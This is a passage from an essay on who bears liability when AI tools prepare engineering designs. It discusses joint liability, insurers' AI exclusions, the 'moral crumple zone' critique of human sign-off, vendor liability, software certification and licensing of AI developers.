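Suppose the driver's losses come to $2 million, and a jury assigns 60% of the fault to the engineering firm, 25% to the vendor and 15% to an immune city. In some states, each defendant pays only its own share, so the firm owes $1.2 million, the vendor owes $500,000, and the driver never recovers the city's $300,000. In a state with full joint liability, the driver can collect the whole $2 million from the firm, which must then seek a contribution from the vendor. The firm could therefore end up paying for the city's and the vendor's shares as well as its own.

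### No ruling yet on AI-prepared engineering

No licensing board or court appears to have published a decision on AI-prepared engineering work by early December 2026. The closest is probably NSPE's Case 24-2, but that was an ethics opinion about an unnamed engineer and carried no penalty.

The absence of rulings doesn't show that the work has been sound. Missouri's board filed its complaint two and a half years after the Hyatt collapse, and the appeal ended in 1988. Complex claims against engineers can now take three to five years to resolve, according to a survey of insurers in NSPE's *Looking Ahead for 2026 Professional Liability Trends* (2025). Many other claims settle privately. A design that an engineer prepared with AI in 2024 might not lead to a published ruling until around 2030, and the ruling might not mention the software.

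In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting cases that ChatGPT had invented. The judge saw nothing inherently improper in using AI, but held the lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they filed. An engineering board would probably reason similarly, though proving that a competent engineer would have rejected a particular beam is harder than proving that a case doesn't exist.

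### What insurers will pay for

Few engineers could pay $2 million themselves, so the driver's compensation may depend on the firm's professional liability (errors and omissions) insurance. Insurers that specialize in engineers and architects don't seem to be dropping firms that use AI. In the 2025 survey by NSPE and two other associations, insurers said most underwriters had not added AI to their criteria but were starting to ask how firms supervise it.

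The broker Lockton's 2026 market report, *Architects & engineers professional liability (A&E)*, similarly describes stable policy terms but closer underwriter attention to firms' AI use and controls. Prices may rise a little. In a poll of 15 insurers covered in Insurance Business' *Most A&E liability insurers plan rate hikes in 2026*, 73% planned modest increases, with AI among several reasons.

Other insurers are more cautious. Insurance Insider's *Lawyers test case for professional liability AI risks* reports that Hamilton began adding broad AI exclusions to professional liability policies as early as 2024, and that Berkley has also drafted one. Jeziorski's *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (2026) reports that exclusions are becoming more common in renewals of cyber, professional and general liability cover.

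In July 2025, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, published generative AI exclusions for general liability insurance. This insurance covers injuries and property damage from a business's operations. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that an insurance marketplace had found 4,078 state filing records for such exclusions by the end of July 2026, and that 2,369 of them were in force. The filings don't show how many businesses have lost cover.

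*Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes the three main versions of the AI exclusion. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. Another removes cover only for advertising injury, and the third applies to products and completed work. Under the broadest wording, a builder who used a chatbot for one estimate could lose cover for a later claim if that estimate contributed to it, even though people did the rest of the job.

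These forms matter more to the workshop's builder than to its engineer, because general liability policies for engineering firms usually exclude design errors anyway. The greater concern for the engineer is the professional policy, which normally covers claims made while it is in force, regardless of when the engineer did the work. A firm that used AI in 2025, when its policy had no AI exclusion, could therefore lack coverage if the driver sues in 2027 and that year's policy has one.

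An insurance policy that doesn't mention AI may still lead to a dispute over cover, as Rosanes (2026) warns in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. Broad AI exclusions could also cause "real confusion and uncertainty", according to John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Since much ordinary engineering software now includes some AI, a firm might not know which of its projects an exclusion applies to.

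Insurers advise firms to adopt a written policy on AI use, but Rechtien concludes that a policy the firm ignores may be worse than none. In the Hyatt case, the engineering firm's own procedures required a detailed check of special connections, and the court counted the missing check against the engineers. Similarly, if a firm promises two independent reviews of every AI design and does only one, a plaintiff can use the firm's policy as evidence against it.

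### Why a machine's lack of accountability might matter

ASCE's policy on AI relies partly on the argument that a machine can't be held accountable. The argument is roughly that an approval exposes people to a risk they didn't choose and usually can't judge, so whoever grants it should have to justify it and should lose something if they were careless. Software can produce a justification, but it has no licence, savings or reputation to lose, so it shouldn't grant approvals.

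The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because somebody else could answer for the software's decision. A city already does this, at least politically, when it lets SolarAPP+ approve rooftop solar systems. The argument shows that some person or organization has to be accountable, but not that a person must approve each design.

One objection is that a company can be accountable without a human signer. Missouri's board revoked the Hyatt firm's certificate as well as the two engineers' licences, and Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion over the 737 MAX. A large vendor can pay far more than an engineer, and it can correct a fault for every customer at once. If the law made the vendor pay for every floor that collapsed because of its software, the vendor would have a strong reason to test the software well.

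Defenders of human sign-off can reply that a company may treat collapses as a cost of doing business. If a company produces 10,000 designs a year and a careful review of each costs $200, skipping the reviews saves $2 million a year. If this causes one extra collapse a year and the company pays $1.5 million for it, the company still saves $500,000.

If an engineer seals 500 of those designs, there is about a 5% chance each year that one of them will collapse. A collapse could end the engineer's career, so the engineer has a reason to insist on the review even though skipping it would be profitable for the company. A regulator could fix the company's incentive with larger penalties, but it would have to know how many reviews the company had skipped, and the engineer is in a better position to know that.

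This reply depends on the threat to an engineer's career leading to better checking. The evidence for that is weak, since telling airline pilots they were accountable didn't significantly improve their performance in a simulator. The engineer also has to be free to refuse approval.

### When the signer mainly absorbs the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a system they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb legal and moral blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

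A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and was the only one to receive a criminal sentence. The example is imperfect because the driver had been streaming a television show instead of watching the road, though investigators also criticized Uber for failing to guard against such inattention.

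Gillum made a version of this objection decades earlier. He testified that he had no authority over the fabricator's employees, so "I cannot accept the responsibility for anything that they do". The principle is fair in general, but it was a poor defence for him because he ran the engineering firm and his own employees reviewed the fabricator's drawings. He could have ordered the calculation, refused to approve the change or disclaimed responsibility for the connection in writing.

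A junior engineer may not be free in practice to refuse to seal a design. Suppose a firm generates ten designs a day and gives an employee 20 minutes to review and seal each one. The employee can legally refuse, but the firm can find somebody who won't. If the licensing board disciplines only the employee after a collapse, the firm can replace them and keep the same schedule. The board should therefore examine the workload as well as the signature, and act against the firm's certificate where the state issues one.

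Some signers deserve the blame even though they had no control over the work. The Virgin Islands engineer who lent his seal for land surveys testified that letting someone else use it was his only role, according to VI Consortium's *Engineering Board Suspends Licenses After Finding Improper Use of Professional Seal*. He could have refused to lend it, and nobody had forced him to take on a review he couldn't do.

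Elish's objection is hardest to answer for a public plan examiner, who chooses neither the software nor the caseload. Immunity may protect the examiner from paying damages, but not from losing their job. A city that wants to hold examiners responsible should at least let them send a plan back for more review time and record how often managers refuse.

The accountability argument works well only when the signer has enough time, knowledge and authority to reject the design. Otherwise, sign-off gives the public someone to blame but adds very little safety.

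### Vendor liability, certified software and licensed developers

The law could instead make the vendor share the cost. The vendor could be liable when its software misreads a clear drawing or applies a wrong rule, regardless of its licence terms. The engineer would remain liable for bad inputs and for errors that a competent review should have caught. In the workshop case, both would pay, because the software misread a drawing clearly marked "storage" and the engineer should have noticed the wrong load.

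Only the vendor can correct an error like SolarAPP+'s faulty shutdown check for every user, so this seems fair. A small vendor might not be able to pay, so the law would probably have to require insurance. It would also need to distinguish a company that sells a structural design tool from the developer of a general chatbot, who may not know that somebody is using it to size a beam.

Regulators could also certify the software in advance. Aviation already has a version of this for the tools that companies use to write and test flight software. A company generally has to show the regulator that a tool is reliable enough for its job, unless people check the tool's output by other means. A building regulator could likewise let engineers skip checking the output of a certified beam calculator, but only for the kinds of beam its certificate covers.

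The certificate would need a demanding standard. Even if a tool gets 99.9% of beams right and its errors are independent, about 4% of floors with 40 beams will have at least one wrong. Certification also suits software that follows fixed rules much better than generative models, which might need a new certificate after every update. The certificate wouldn't cover the site, so somebody would still have to find out what the owner planned to store upstairs.

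The NSPE position statement calls for anyone who designs, develops, deploys or oversees AI with a direct impact on public safety to meet the same standards as a professional engineer. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) goes further and would require a licence to build any commercial AI product. Sharma blames AI's failures largely on engineers who don't know how to build better systems or whose employers tell them not to, and argues that a profession with its own standards could resist pressure from employers.

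A licence could give a developer a reason to refuse to release a dangerous tool, much as it gives the workshop's engineer a reason not to seal a weak floor. But many people may contribute to one model, and NSPE doesn't say how direct the impact on safety must be. A programmer who improves how a model reads PDFs may affect thousands of buildings without ever working on a structural product. Existing industry exemptions would probably also cover many AI developers unless legislatures narrowed them. NSPE represents licensed engineers, so it has an interest in more work requiring a licence.

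There has also been little demand for software engineering licences. NCEES introduced a professional examination in software engineering in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Few employers required the licence, so programmers had little reason to get it. An AI licence would need new examinations and a law requiring people to take them.

A narrower rule seems more practical. The law could require a licensed structural engineer to take responsible charge of each release of a tool that designs or checks buildings. The engineer could set the tests, define which structures the tool may handle and decide whether an update is safe enough to sell, even though they couldn't inspect every part of a model. The law would also have to stop the company from overruling the engineer, since an engineer who can't block a release is in the same position as the employee with 20 minutes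 per design.
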